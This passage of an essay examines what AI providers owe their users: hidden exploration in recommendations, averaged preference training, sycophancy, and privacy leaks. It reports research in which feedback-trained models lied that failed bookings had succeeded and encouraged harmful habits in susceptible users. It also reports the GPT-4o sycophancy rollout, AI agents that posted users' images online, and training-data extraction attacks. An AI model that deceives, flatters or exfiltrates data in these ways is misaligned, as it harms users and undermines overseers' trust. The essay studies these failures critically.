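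But the assistant's estimate is no longer like a doctor's hunch once it rests on millions of past disputes. Outside experts have never seen those records, so they may disagree only because they know less than the provider. The provider also can't restore equipoise by withholding the estimate from the assistant. Freedman rejected a similar arrangement in medicine, in which investigators agree not to look at interim results. He argued that a doctor has a duty to find out what bears on her patient's treatment, and that agreeing to stay ignorant is like not calling the laboratory for a test result.

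Adaptive methods make the excuse even weaker. Critics of adaptive medical trials say that equipoise, or uncertainty about which treatment is better, is gone once the odds of assignment favour one treatment. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* replies that this objection assumes the odds reflect a single agent's beliefs about the treatments. In a personal assistant that uses Thompson sampling, the odds do reflect a single agent's beliefs, because the share of users who get the new approach equals the system's current probability that it is better.

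Averages can also hide large differences between people. Suppose the old and new approaches perform almost equally well across all users, but for users with a courier's receipt, like Ana, the old one wins 75% of disputes and the new one 60%. Experts looking at the overall figures could reasonably disagree about which is better, but the assistant would have good evidence that the old one is better for Ana. Medical researchers have begun to consider this kind of evidence about individual patients. *The use of patient-specific equipoise to support shared decision-making for clinical care* (Selker, Daudelin and colleagues, 2019) connects equipoise for the individual patient with predictive models. A provider could similarly test the new approach only on users for whom its own estimates are close and uncertain. Expert disagreement would then support the test, but it cannot justify giving Ana an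 approach when good evidence about her own case counts against it.

Without a test, though, users may get the new approach anyway. Darsaut and Raymond (2021), in *Ethical care requires pragmatic care research to guide medical practice under uncertainty*, argue that doctors routinely use promising treatments nobody has properly checked, and that patients would be safer if they could get such treatments only inside a trial, with a 50% chance of receiving proven care instead. Providers can make the same mistake on a larger scale. If this one released the new approach to a million users because it sounded promising, the expected loss would be 20,000 refunds. A test protects even the people in it compared with such a release, but not compared with keeping the old approach, which is what Ana would choose for this bill.

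### Getting people to explore by telling them less

Freedman thought that a doctor with a decided preference, based on more than a hunch, might have to disclose it. If the assistant likewise told Ana that the old approach looked 2 points better, she would have no selfish reason to accept the new one. In 2014, the economists Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry and the computer scientist Yishay Mansour asked how a planner who can recommend options but not impose them might still get self-interested people to explore. Their answer relies on the planner having seen earlier users' results that the next user has not.

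Kremer and colleagues mainly studied two options with fixed payoffs. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) extended the idea to more options and to results that vary by chance. Its algorithms hide one exploratory recommendation among many that reflect the best current evidence. A user can't tell which kind she has received, but most reflect the best evidence, so her best choice is to follow the recommendation. If the planner published everything it knew, each user would pick the option that looked best, and together they would behave like the greedy algorithm.

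A variation on the bill example shows what the user gives up. Suppose the old approach wins 70% of disputes with half of all phone companies and 50% with the other half. The provider knows which kind Ana's company is, but she doesn't. The new approach is still expected to win 58% of disputes with either kind.

With honest advice, Ana would accept the new approach only if hers were a 50% company, and her overall chance of a refund would be 64%, the average of 58% and 70%. Suppose instead that the assistant gives only a bare recommendation, and recommends the new approach for every 50% company and just under two-thirds of the 70% companies. If Ana gets that recommendation, she should put the old approach's chances slightly below the new approach's 58%, so she agrees. By a formula Slivkins derives for such cases, the provider can get people to try the new approach almost 83% of the time this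 way, compared with 50% under full disclosure. Ana's overall chance of a refund falls to about 60%.

Mansour and colleagues describe such schemes as fair because exploration does not reduce anyone's expected benefit. A user can always ignore the recommendation and take the option that looked best at first. This is true of Ana, who would have a 60% chance without advice. But people expect a loyal adviser to use what it knows on their behalf, and Ana's chance is 4 percentage points lower than it would be with honest advice. In almost a third of all cases, the assistant would steer a user to an approach with a 58% chance when the provider knew from its records that the old one had a 70% chance.

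This need not involve an outright lie. The theory assumes that users know the general policy and trust the planner to follow it, so a provider could announce that some recommendations are exploratory. But it could not tell Ana whether hers is one of them, or what its records show about her company. Fried's lucidity would entitle her to facts of this kind. Mansour and colleagues note that medical trials also withhold interim results, to keep doctors and patients from favouring whichever treatment is ahead, but patients in those trials at least know they are taking part.

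People may also refuse to behave as the theory requires. Slivkins acknowledges that the standard model leaves out users' dislike of being singled out for exploration and their reluctance to follow advice that comes without evidence. The planner in these models has to persuade people because they make the final choice. A personal agent can skip the persuasion, which is worse for the user. Ana has already handed the choice to her assistant, so it could send the formal notice without first recommending it to her.

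Other researchers have proposed paying people to explore instead. Mansour and colleagues worry that payment would attract an unrepresentative group, such as poorer patients, and that money can't fully make up for a bad medical outcome. The second worry hardly applies to a phone bill. If all 1,000 disputes were worth $180 each, the provider could cover the expected loss for $3,600. It could tell Ana that the new approach looks slightly worse, offer her $3.60 or a little more, and let her decide.

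### Who pays, and when nobody has to

A random draw gives everyone the same chance of being tested on, but learning systems that adapt to each user can burden some users more than others. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, treat exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, and ask whether a majority can also impose it on a minority. In their model, each option has a list of features describing the option, the user or both. The expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, with the same unknown weights for everyone.

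Raghavan and colleagues compared the minority's regret when an algorithm serves the whole population with its regret when the algorithm serves the minority alone. They constructed a case, based loosely on driving directions, for LinUCB, a standard algorithm that uses optimistic estimates for uncertain options. The minority's regret stayed below a fixed limit when LinUCB served the minority alone, however many users arrived, but grew in proportion to the square root of the number of users when the majority was also present. In a slightly different case, the majority's presence helped the minority by the same order of magnitude. They also proved that no algorithm can always give the minority the better of the two results.

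This is a worst case built by theorists, and it gives little evidence of how often real systems harm minorities. It does show that more users do not always mean better service for each group while a system is learning. The harm arises even though a single policy in the model would be best for everybody, so it does not depend on the groups wanting conflicting things.

Deliberate exploration is sometimes unnecessary, because an assistant that does its best for each user will still try a range of options if its users differ enough. It might send a formal notice for people with written proof and ask for a supervisor for people without it, learning about both approaches without giving anyone the one that looks worse. Raghavan and colleagues modelled this variety by adding a small random change to every feature of every option. A greedy algorithm that updated in batches then came close to the best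 average regret any algorithm could achieve on the same problem, and the harm to minorities nearly disappeared. Its regret grew no faster than about T^(1/3), where T is the number of users, or roughly 100 for a million users, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020), a later version of the work, explains that the greedy algorithm does well because the data it collects are enough to simulate a run of any other algorithm.

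Slivkins describes the assumptions behind such results as strong. They let the system apply what it learns from one option to others through the shared weights, but this may not work for an approach unlike anything the assistant has tried. Variety among users also doesn't help if the new approach looks worse for all of them, as in the original bill test, where every user faced the same 58% and 60%.

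When there are two kinds of phone company, the provider does better to start with customers of the 50% companies. For them the new approach is already the best available, with an expected gain of 8 points, so the assistant can try it openly and out of loyalty to them. If it does well, the provider may have good reason to expect it to beat 70% at the other companies too. If the results don't carry over, the assistant will still have to try the approach on a first customer at one of those companies.

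## Does an assistant trained on everyone's feedback serve each person well?

Even if the provider runs no experiments on Ana and keeps all her secrets, it still trains one assistant on the ratings and choices of millions of people and gives the result to all of them. This can serve Ana poorly if she needs something that most people don't, or if she gives high ratings to answers that don't help her.

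### From choices to scores

A reward model trained on comparisons usually turns its scores into predictions with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same request, the chance that someone prefers a to b is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

The best fit is the set of scores that makes people's actual choices most probable. If 90% of people pick a over b, a's score will be about 2.2 higher than b's.

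The formula assumes that everyone shares the same scores and that disagreement is noise. If a tenth of users always want something different, the fitted scores are the same as if every user had wanted it one time in ten.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the person is. They proved that when there is hidden context and enough data on every pair of answers, the fitted scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who would pick it over another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

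### Ninety users and ten

Suppose 100 people ask their assistants about a lease. Ninety of them gain 1 unit each from a short answer and nothing from a long one. The other ten, whose leases have unusual clauses, gain 20 units each from a long answer and nothing from a short one.

| | Gain to the 90 | Gain to the 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers for everyone | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Long answers for everyone | 0 | 200 | 200 |
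| Each person's preferred length | 90 | 200 | 290 |

Suppose that, among 100 users, ninety each gain 1 unit of benefit from getting short answers, and the other ten each gain 20 from getting long ones. Short answers win 90% of the votes and so get the higher score, and training towards that score gives everyone short answers. Long answers would have done more than twice as much good in total, with 200 units of benefit instead of 90.

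The provider could not detect this from the votes. If the ten gained only 2 each from long answers, short ones would be better for the group by 90 to 20, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such choices can always rank answers by their average benefit. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from richer families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Poorer students then miss information they need to work out how to afford college.

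With more than two answers, the Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose 55 people rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one last, while 45 rank medium first, then long, then short. If the provider compares only short and medium, short wins by 55 to 45. If it adds the long answer, medium wins because it is preferred in 72.5% of its pairwise comparisons, against 55% for short, although nobody ranked the long answer first. The provider's choice of which answers to show people can therefore change what the assistant learns. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this kind of voting may be one reason assistants can feel like "the safe average".

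Averaging often does no harm. If people's differences are like random noise with the same spread for every answer, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn against always favouring whoever cares most, because catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

People's inconsistency can help too, because those with little at stake tend to choose more erratically. If the ninety pick short answers only 55% of the time and the ten pick long ones 98% of the time, long answers win with 50.3% of the votes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a model of this kind to study how far training can fall short. Its measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any assistant could deliver to the average benefit the trained one delivers. Distortion depends on β, which is higher when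 people's choices follow their interests more closely.

With one comparison from each user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. If β is 10, even the best method may deliver only a fifth of the achievable benefit. Standard training may deliver a tenth, or far less if the provider also keeps the new model close to the original, as providers usually do. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the β/2 guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no rival would beat in a head-to-head vote. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit ordinary users lose.

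Even a perfect result on this measure would not protect everyone. If the ten gained 5 each from long answers, short answers would be best on average, so the ten would still get nothing.

The problem can arise even when everybody wants the same thing, as in medicine. Aggregation bias occurs when one model covers groups for whom the same measurement means different things. Suppose a test result signals a 10% risk of a heart attack for nine patients in ten and a 30% risk for the tenth. A model that cannot tell them apart will predict the average, 12%, for all of them. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 15%, the tenth patient will not be treated.

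### Personalised training

The obvious solution is to stop averaging feedback across users. If the assistant could identify which users needed long answers, it could give all 100 what suits them, for a total gain of 290. Some medical systems already aim at this. *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* (Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues, 2024) describes devices that could keep adjusting to one patient, for example to predict that person's seizures, and distinguishes this from learning for the sake of future patients. For language models, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) proposes small add-on components that a provider could store for each user and switch between. A reward model can also take a user's past choices as an extra input, which reveals some of the hidden context.

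Tests of personalised reward models have given mixed results. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. Training a separate reward model for each user worked well, but a method that also learned from other users did up to 6% better, so personalisation can depend on pooling users' feedback. Personalisation had more room to help where people disagreed more. When five people judged summaries of Reddit posts, the majority's choice matched each person's own at least 81% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Where users strongly disagreed, the methods' performance differed by up to 36%.

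Dong and colleagues also found that personalised reward models did up to 20% worse on tests of safety and reasoning. The study used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and two of its datasets relied on simulated users, so these figures are weak evidence about current products.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reward models predicted the choices of users with common and uncommon tastes. The table shows some of the results on two test datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP. Random guessing would score 50%.

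| Reward model | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| GPO (personalised) | 34% | 89% | 34% | 78% |
| P-RLHF (personalised) | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| PAFO (personalised) | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

A reward model that is right about a group's preferences only 31% of the time harms that group, because training on it pushes the assistant towards answers its members dislike. GPO, a method meant to adapt to different people, made the problem worse on one dataset and barely helped on the other. PAFO trains a specialist reward model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce their outputs. It removed most of the gap between groups on DSP without making results worse for the majority. However, PAFO requires each user's group label during training, and a provider may not have those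 labels for people with rare needs.

Personalisation is even harder when the system knows little about the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair were good in general, but only one covered what a particular user had wanted to know. Models built for personalisation, working with a single question per user, picked the right answer between 49% and 68% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger general model, reached almost 76% in its best subject without seeing the user's history. The comparison partly reflects the size of the models, but it also suggests that good general judgement can work better than limited information about the user.

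Real people's judgments are also hard to predict. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores for personalised replies correlated only about 0.3 with human ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The human judges agreed only moderately with one another, and none was the user the reply was written for. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes that some studies find a clear gain from personalised methods, while others find that ordinary methods do as well or better.

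So a provider can reduce the harm of averaging, especially for users who leave a long record, but it can't yet count on personalised training to remove it. Even an exact prediction of what Ana would choose helps her only if she would choose well. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also warns that a reward model trained only on one person's past feedback may exaggerate her earlier judgments and make it easier for an assistant to score well without giving her what she wants.

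### Ratings as a stand-in for interests

When Ana's assistant reports that the phone company has agreed to a refund, she might give the message a thumbs-up before she can know whether the money will arrive. Training on such ratings rewards whatever makes a good impression at the time.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on user feedback could lead to. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. In each of several rounds, the model held new conversations, the simulated users gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. These covered therapy-style talk, travel and other bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics, with about 128,000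 different starting points.

In the booking conversations, the model's booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so the model learned to report that the booking had gone through or to question whether the user should make the trip.

In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. This happened even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

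A majority vote among users would have protected the 2%, because the other 98% preferred good advice. But the model could see clues about each user in the conversation, so it could earn high ratings from both groups by treating them differently. Personalised training is meant to provide this ability, but when feedback rewards bad advice, it exposes vulnerable people to harm that a majority vote would have prevented.

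Williams and colleagues had limited success with fixes. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove bad conversations before training often helped, but in the booking case the trained model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often didn't change after training, and in the version with 2% susceptible users they were no different from the original model's. The experiment used simulated users and models of modest size, so it shows that such harm can occur but not how often.

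Five months later, a problem of this kind appeared in a real product. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

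Ratings then misled OpenAI a second time. Before the release, a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. Since OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to check whether the training had worked, the check was likely to miss the same fault.

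OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised more personalisation, since one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. Personalisation would help people who want a different style, but it would do less for someone who enjoys flattery and makes worse decisions because of it.

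### Sycophancy in newer models

Work from late 2026 has complicated many researchers' view that sycophancy comes mainly from training on human preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models had learned from example answers chosen by their developers, and they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

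Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences. But they studied small models trained on fixed sets of comparisons, whereas GPT-4o's update used ratings from a live product, so their result doesn't rule out thumbs-up signals as a cause.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, suggests that how much feedback favors agreeable answers depends on whom a developer asks and how. The study separated deserved agreement from inappropriate agreement, in which a model goes along with a claim it should correct. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models' answers, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap grew to 23.4 points when the user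 had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, a project that recruited annotators in five countries, the overall gap was 1.5 points, and the gap for those invalid claims was −2.3 points, meaning that the less agreeable answer won slightly more often. Feedback from a product's thumbs-up button is probably more like Chatbot Arena's, because in both cases people judge answers to their own questions.

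Providers can also use an AI system to judge answers, but this doesn't guarantee a better signal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble and trained a small model on each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9%, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values.

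The largest effect in the study came from personalisation after training. Fourteen models were each given a paragraph describing a person just before the user's question. When it described the user, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 points. A description of somebody else made little difference. Saved memory could therefore spare Ana an answer meant for the average tenant, but it could also make the assistant more likely to agree with her when she has misread her lease.

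Without any description, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to almost 48% across models. The matching description raised the rate by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Developers can evidently build assistants that rarely agree when they shouldn't, at least on these tests with invented users. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures may not hold for later models.

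Flattery can also affect people other than the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which 11 models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. If Ana and her landlord both ask such an assistant about the rent increase, each may be told that the other is being unreasonable, which may make it harder for them to settle.

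### From a mistake to disloyalty

A provider that wanted only to help its users could still make all these errors. If its reward model doesn't account for the ten, or its ratings reward flattery, the provider may just be bad at measuring what people need. That is incompetence, but Lange argues that it can become disloyalty when a provider leaves a known fault alone because fixing it would reduce engagement.

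Suppose Ana's provider trains its assistant on user ratings, and users give higher ratings when the assistant tells them they have a strong case. Some of them then turn down good settlements. Until the provider discovers this, it is making a mistake. If it then needs two months to build a better measure and relies less on ratings in the meantime, it is still trying to serve its users. But if it has a correction ready and doesn't use it because more candid answers would reduce weekly use by 2%, it is keeping the same training signal for its own benefit and against Ana's interests.

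By OpenAI's account, the GPT-4o episode looks more like incompetence. The company withdrew the update within days, even though the users who tried it first had seemed to like it. Its conduct before the release is harder to excuse, because it had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release. OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time, and Williams and colleagues had already published their results. If OpenAI released another update without such a test, it would be much harder to call that a mistake.

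Averaging users' feedback raises a different problem, because the provider may gain nothing from it. If a single model has to give everyone the same kind of answer, some users lose whatever the provider decides. Short answers favour the ninety users over the ten, and long answers do the reverse. The provider can't use this as a defence once the assistant can ask users which they need or remember what they chose last time. The provider might still object to the cost, and no adviser owes a client unlimited effort. The strength of that objection depends on what the ten stand to lose. Cost might justify answering in a style someone dislikes, but it would hardly justify leaving out a grant that would pay for college.

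A provider could avoid the charge of disloyalty by never checking whether its users disagree, so it also matters what it could have discovered. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which reveals hidden disagreement. They tested it on two sets of human choices, one made for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores on the separate sets. When they mixed the sets without labels, the figure fell to 53%. A provider could use the same method to find questions on which its users want different things, even without knowing what each user wants.

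Harm to a susceptible 2% is harder to find because those users rate the assistant well and the average rating still looks good. Williams and colleagues found that another language model could spot the overt cases by reading conversations like those used in training, though it often missed the subtler ones. Outsiders can run standard tests, but only the provider has the training conversations needed for this check.

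## Can what one user reveals be used against that user or another?

The conversations that would help a provider find out whom its assistant is harming also contain things users want to keep private. Ana's record, for example, includes the most she would pay in rent. A landlord could use such records against her in two ways. Her own record could be exposed to him, because a model repeats her figure, a shared memory returns it or someone inside the company passes it on. Or his assistant could have only general knowledge of how tenants like her usually bargain, learned from thousands of records that need not include hers. Providers have several tools against exposure, but these do almost nothing about the harm from general knowledge.

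### Models that repeat their training data

A language model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the passage word for word. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, looked for such passages in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on public web pages. They generated hundreds of thousands of samples and picked out 1,800 that looked memorised, for instance because GPT-2 assigned them a much higher probability than a smaller model did. 604 of these were copies of training text, and some contained private people's names, phone numbers and addresses. Some of the copied text had appeared in only one training document.

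Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted training data from ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They asked it to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever. After many repetitions, the model began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. With about $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details.

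Both teams could confirm their finds because the passages were also on the web or in datasets they could check. Outsiders can't do that with private chats, so there is little public evidence of how often models repeat users' conversations. Both teams also attacked models that are now old. OpenAI says its safeguards include removing duplicates, since models memorise repeated text more easily, and training its models not to reproduce their training data. But its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* says some of the data may include personal information.

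A memorised rent limit would be of use to Ana's landlord only if the same passage also named the street or her son's school.

### Leaks through memory

Memory systems can leak more directly, because they store text for agents to look up. If every user's notes are in one store, a search for a tenant's rent limit may return the closest match, whoever it belongs to. In tests using invented people with profiles written by a language model, *MemLeak* (2026) traced leaks between users to this kind of pooled search. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), any one of three fixes could block that route in those tests: separate stores, a filter by note owner, or an ownership check on the search results.

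*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied sycophancy) showing that ordinary use can leak one user's information to another, even when nobody attacks the system.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured leaks in a memory shared by groups of agents, which it calls fleets. In 164 tests, an agent searched for entries outside its permitted scope, and the search returned them 43.9% of the time. Requests that gave an entry's exact identifier succeeded every time. The barrier between fleets held in all 80 tests, although a sample of that size can't rule out a leak rate of up to about 4.6%. The system was not a consumer assistant, so these figures don't measure Ana's risk, but they show that a system can enforce one boundary well and another badly. Hu and colleagues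 kept each user's preferences in a separate store, but in their ethics statement they still call for consent and safeguards against unintended sharing before anyone uses ShareMem with real people.

Ana's private memory can also leak through what her assistant writes to other people. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gave a model a random selection of facts from a user's stored profile, then tested whether its replies revealed if a particular fact had been included. One reply revealed the fact by repeating that the user had four days of leave. Another never mentioned the fact being tested, but the method could still detect its influence with some success.

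An assistant that has Ana's limit in its input may therefore write a slightly different letter from one that doesn't, and a landlord's agent could look for the difference. The researchers tested only whether a fact was present, but they note that a series of such yes-or-no guesses can narrow down a value. The provider could keep the limit out of the model's input whenever the assistant writes to the landlord, but the assistant would then have to bargain without knowing when to stop.

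### Staff and internal systems

A record can also leak before any model learns from it, since people and software inside the company handle it first. OpenAI's staff and contractors can read some chats even after a user opts out of training. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* also allows the company to monitor any user-submitted content to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse.

*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes weak access, in which someone or something acquires personal information, from strong access, in which another mind perceives or understands it. A contractor who reads a chat about Ana's son has strong access, while a training system that stores the chat may have only weak access, which many people would mind less. But weak access can also do practical harm, as in the paper's example of an algorithm that turns down a mortgage application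 using personal information that no one has read.

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a leak from its internal systems in which its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, called it the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data. OpenAI counted 53 instances. Most reports took this to mean 53 images, though The Brussels Times (2026), in *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online*, said it could also mean 53 users with several images each.

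OpenAI said the agents had sent out data from its internal training and testing systems. The images were there because the company trains on de-identified user data. It is unclear from OpenAI's public account whether the agents were working with these images for a task or had gone looking for them. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, wrote only that the agents had "apparently" reached the images by accessing training data. OpenAI declined to say when the agents posted the images or whether the images showed real people, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

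The users had allowed training on their data, but perhaps without actively choosing to. The Brussels Times reported that they "had agreed" to it, while Mills wrote that their data was eligible because they had not opted out. Both descriptions can fit the same person, because training is on by default for personal accounts. None of these users had agreed to publication, and OpenAI called the posting inappropriate.

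OpenAI had put the leaked images through its usual filter for personal details. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that the company said it could not link the images back to accounts, so it has no obvious way to tell the people affected. A photograph can still identify someone by a face or a front door after all names are removed. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that de-identified data might still contain personal details.

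OpenAI said the leaks happened before it added safeguards in response to an earlier break-in by its agents at the AI company Hugging Face. By late September it had worked with the hosting sites to remove most of the images. Fifty-three is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but the company was still reviewing its agents' logs and expected that to take months.

### A landlord who never sees Ana's record

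Suppose Ana later moves to a smaller flat. She offers $1,000 a month and would pay up to $1,100. Her assistant keeps that limit secret, she has opted out of training, and nothing leaks. All the figures are illustrative.

The landlord's agent could settle now at $1,040 or hold out for $1,080. If Ana accepts $1,080, the landlord gains $40 a month, or $480 over a year. If she walks away, the flat stands empty for a month before someone else takes it at $1,040, so he loses $1,040. Holding out is worth it only if the chance that she accepts, p, satisfies

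480p > 1,040(1 − p),

which means p must be above about 68%.

An agent with no relevant experience might guess that half of tenants would accept $1,080, and so settle at $1,040. But this landlord's agent runs on the same pooled system as Ana's. Thousands of tenants have told their assistants what they could afford and then negotiated, and from those records the system has learned that 85% of tenants who open this way will accept $1,080.

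| | Without the pooled lesson | With the pooled lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Ana accepts $1,080 | 50% | 85% |
| Landlord's expected gain from holding out | −$280 | $252 |
| Monthly rent agreed | $1,040 | $1,080 |
| Ana's rent for the year | $12,480 | $12,960 |

Ana accepts $1,080 because it is still below her limit, and she pays $480 more over the year. Nobody has seen her data. Opting out didn't help her because the system learned from other tenants. If there were 100,000 of them, adding Ana's record would have changed the 85% by at most 0.001 percentage points.

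Most accounts of privacy have trouble describing what went wrong here. Register and colleagues describe the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy means information flows in ways that suit its context. To judge a flow, one identifies the person the information is about, the sender, the receiver, the type of information and the rule for passing it on. The theory easily explains what was wrong with the leaked images, since nothing in a training setting allows a user's picture to go to an image-hosting site. It is harder to apply to the rent case, where the landlord's agent receives a fact about tenants in general rather than about a particular person. Register and colleagues say that groups may have a privacy of their own but leave that question for other work.

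Ana's assistant could use the pool too. If it has learned that landlords rarely hold out once a flat has been empty for a month, it might get her the flat for $1,020. If both sides have equally good information, the pool might leave rents about the same, or mainly help people reach a deal sooner. So pooled learning could lead to the $480 loss but wouldn't necessarily do so.

But the two sides may not contribute equally. Under the two-tiered system that King and colleagues described, a large landlord with a business account could use a model that has learned from tenants' frank conversations while keeping his own out of training. Ana's assistant would know much less about how he bargains. Lawyers face strict rules about acting for both sides of a deal, but those rules concern clients in the same matter, whereas the landlord's advantage comes from strangers' earlier negotiations.

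### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system outputs. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one person's data. A randomised procedure M, such as a way of training a model, is differentially private if for every set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The second number, δ (delta), is a very small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Leaving δ aside, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with Ana's data as without it.

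Differential privacy also limits what an outsider can find out. Suppose a landlord thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana's record was in the training data. With ε = 0.1, studying the model can raise his confidence to at most 52.5%. With ε = 8, it could rise to 99.97%, so a provider that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε has promised very little.

The promise also depends on what counts as one person's data. A provider may protect each record separately, so that D and D′ differ by a single conversation. But Ana may have had 50 conversations about her rent. If ε = 0.1 for each conversation, the limit for all 50 together is ε = 5, which allows the landlord's confidence to rise from 50% to 99.3%. To protect the user, the provider has to treat everything she contributed as one unit, which is harder because the procedure has to hide a much larger change in the data.

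To train a language model this way, a developer usually computes how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. Limiting the size of each change stops any one example from having a large effect, and the noise hides the remaining effect. The noise also makes it harder for the model to learn, so the developer needs more data and computing power to get an equally good result.

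In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters trained from scratch with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in ten billion, applied to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Google prompted the model with the openings of texts from its training data and detected no memorisation. However, training it this way made it much less accurate. VaultGemma answered about 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with about 40% for an ordinary Google model of similar size. Google described VaultGemma's overall usefulness as close to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

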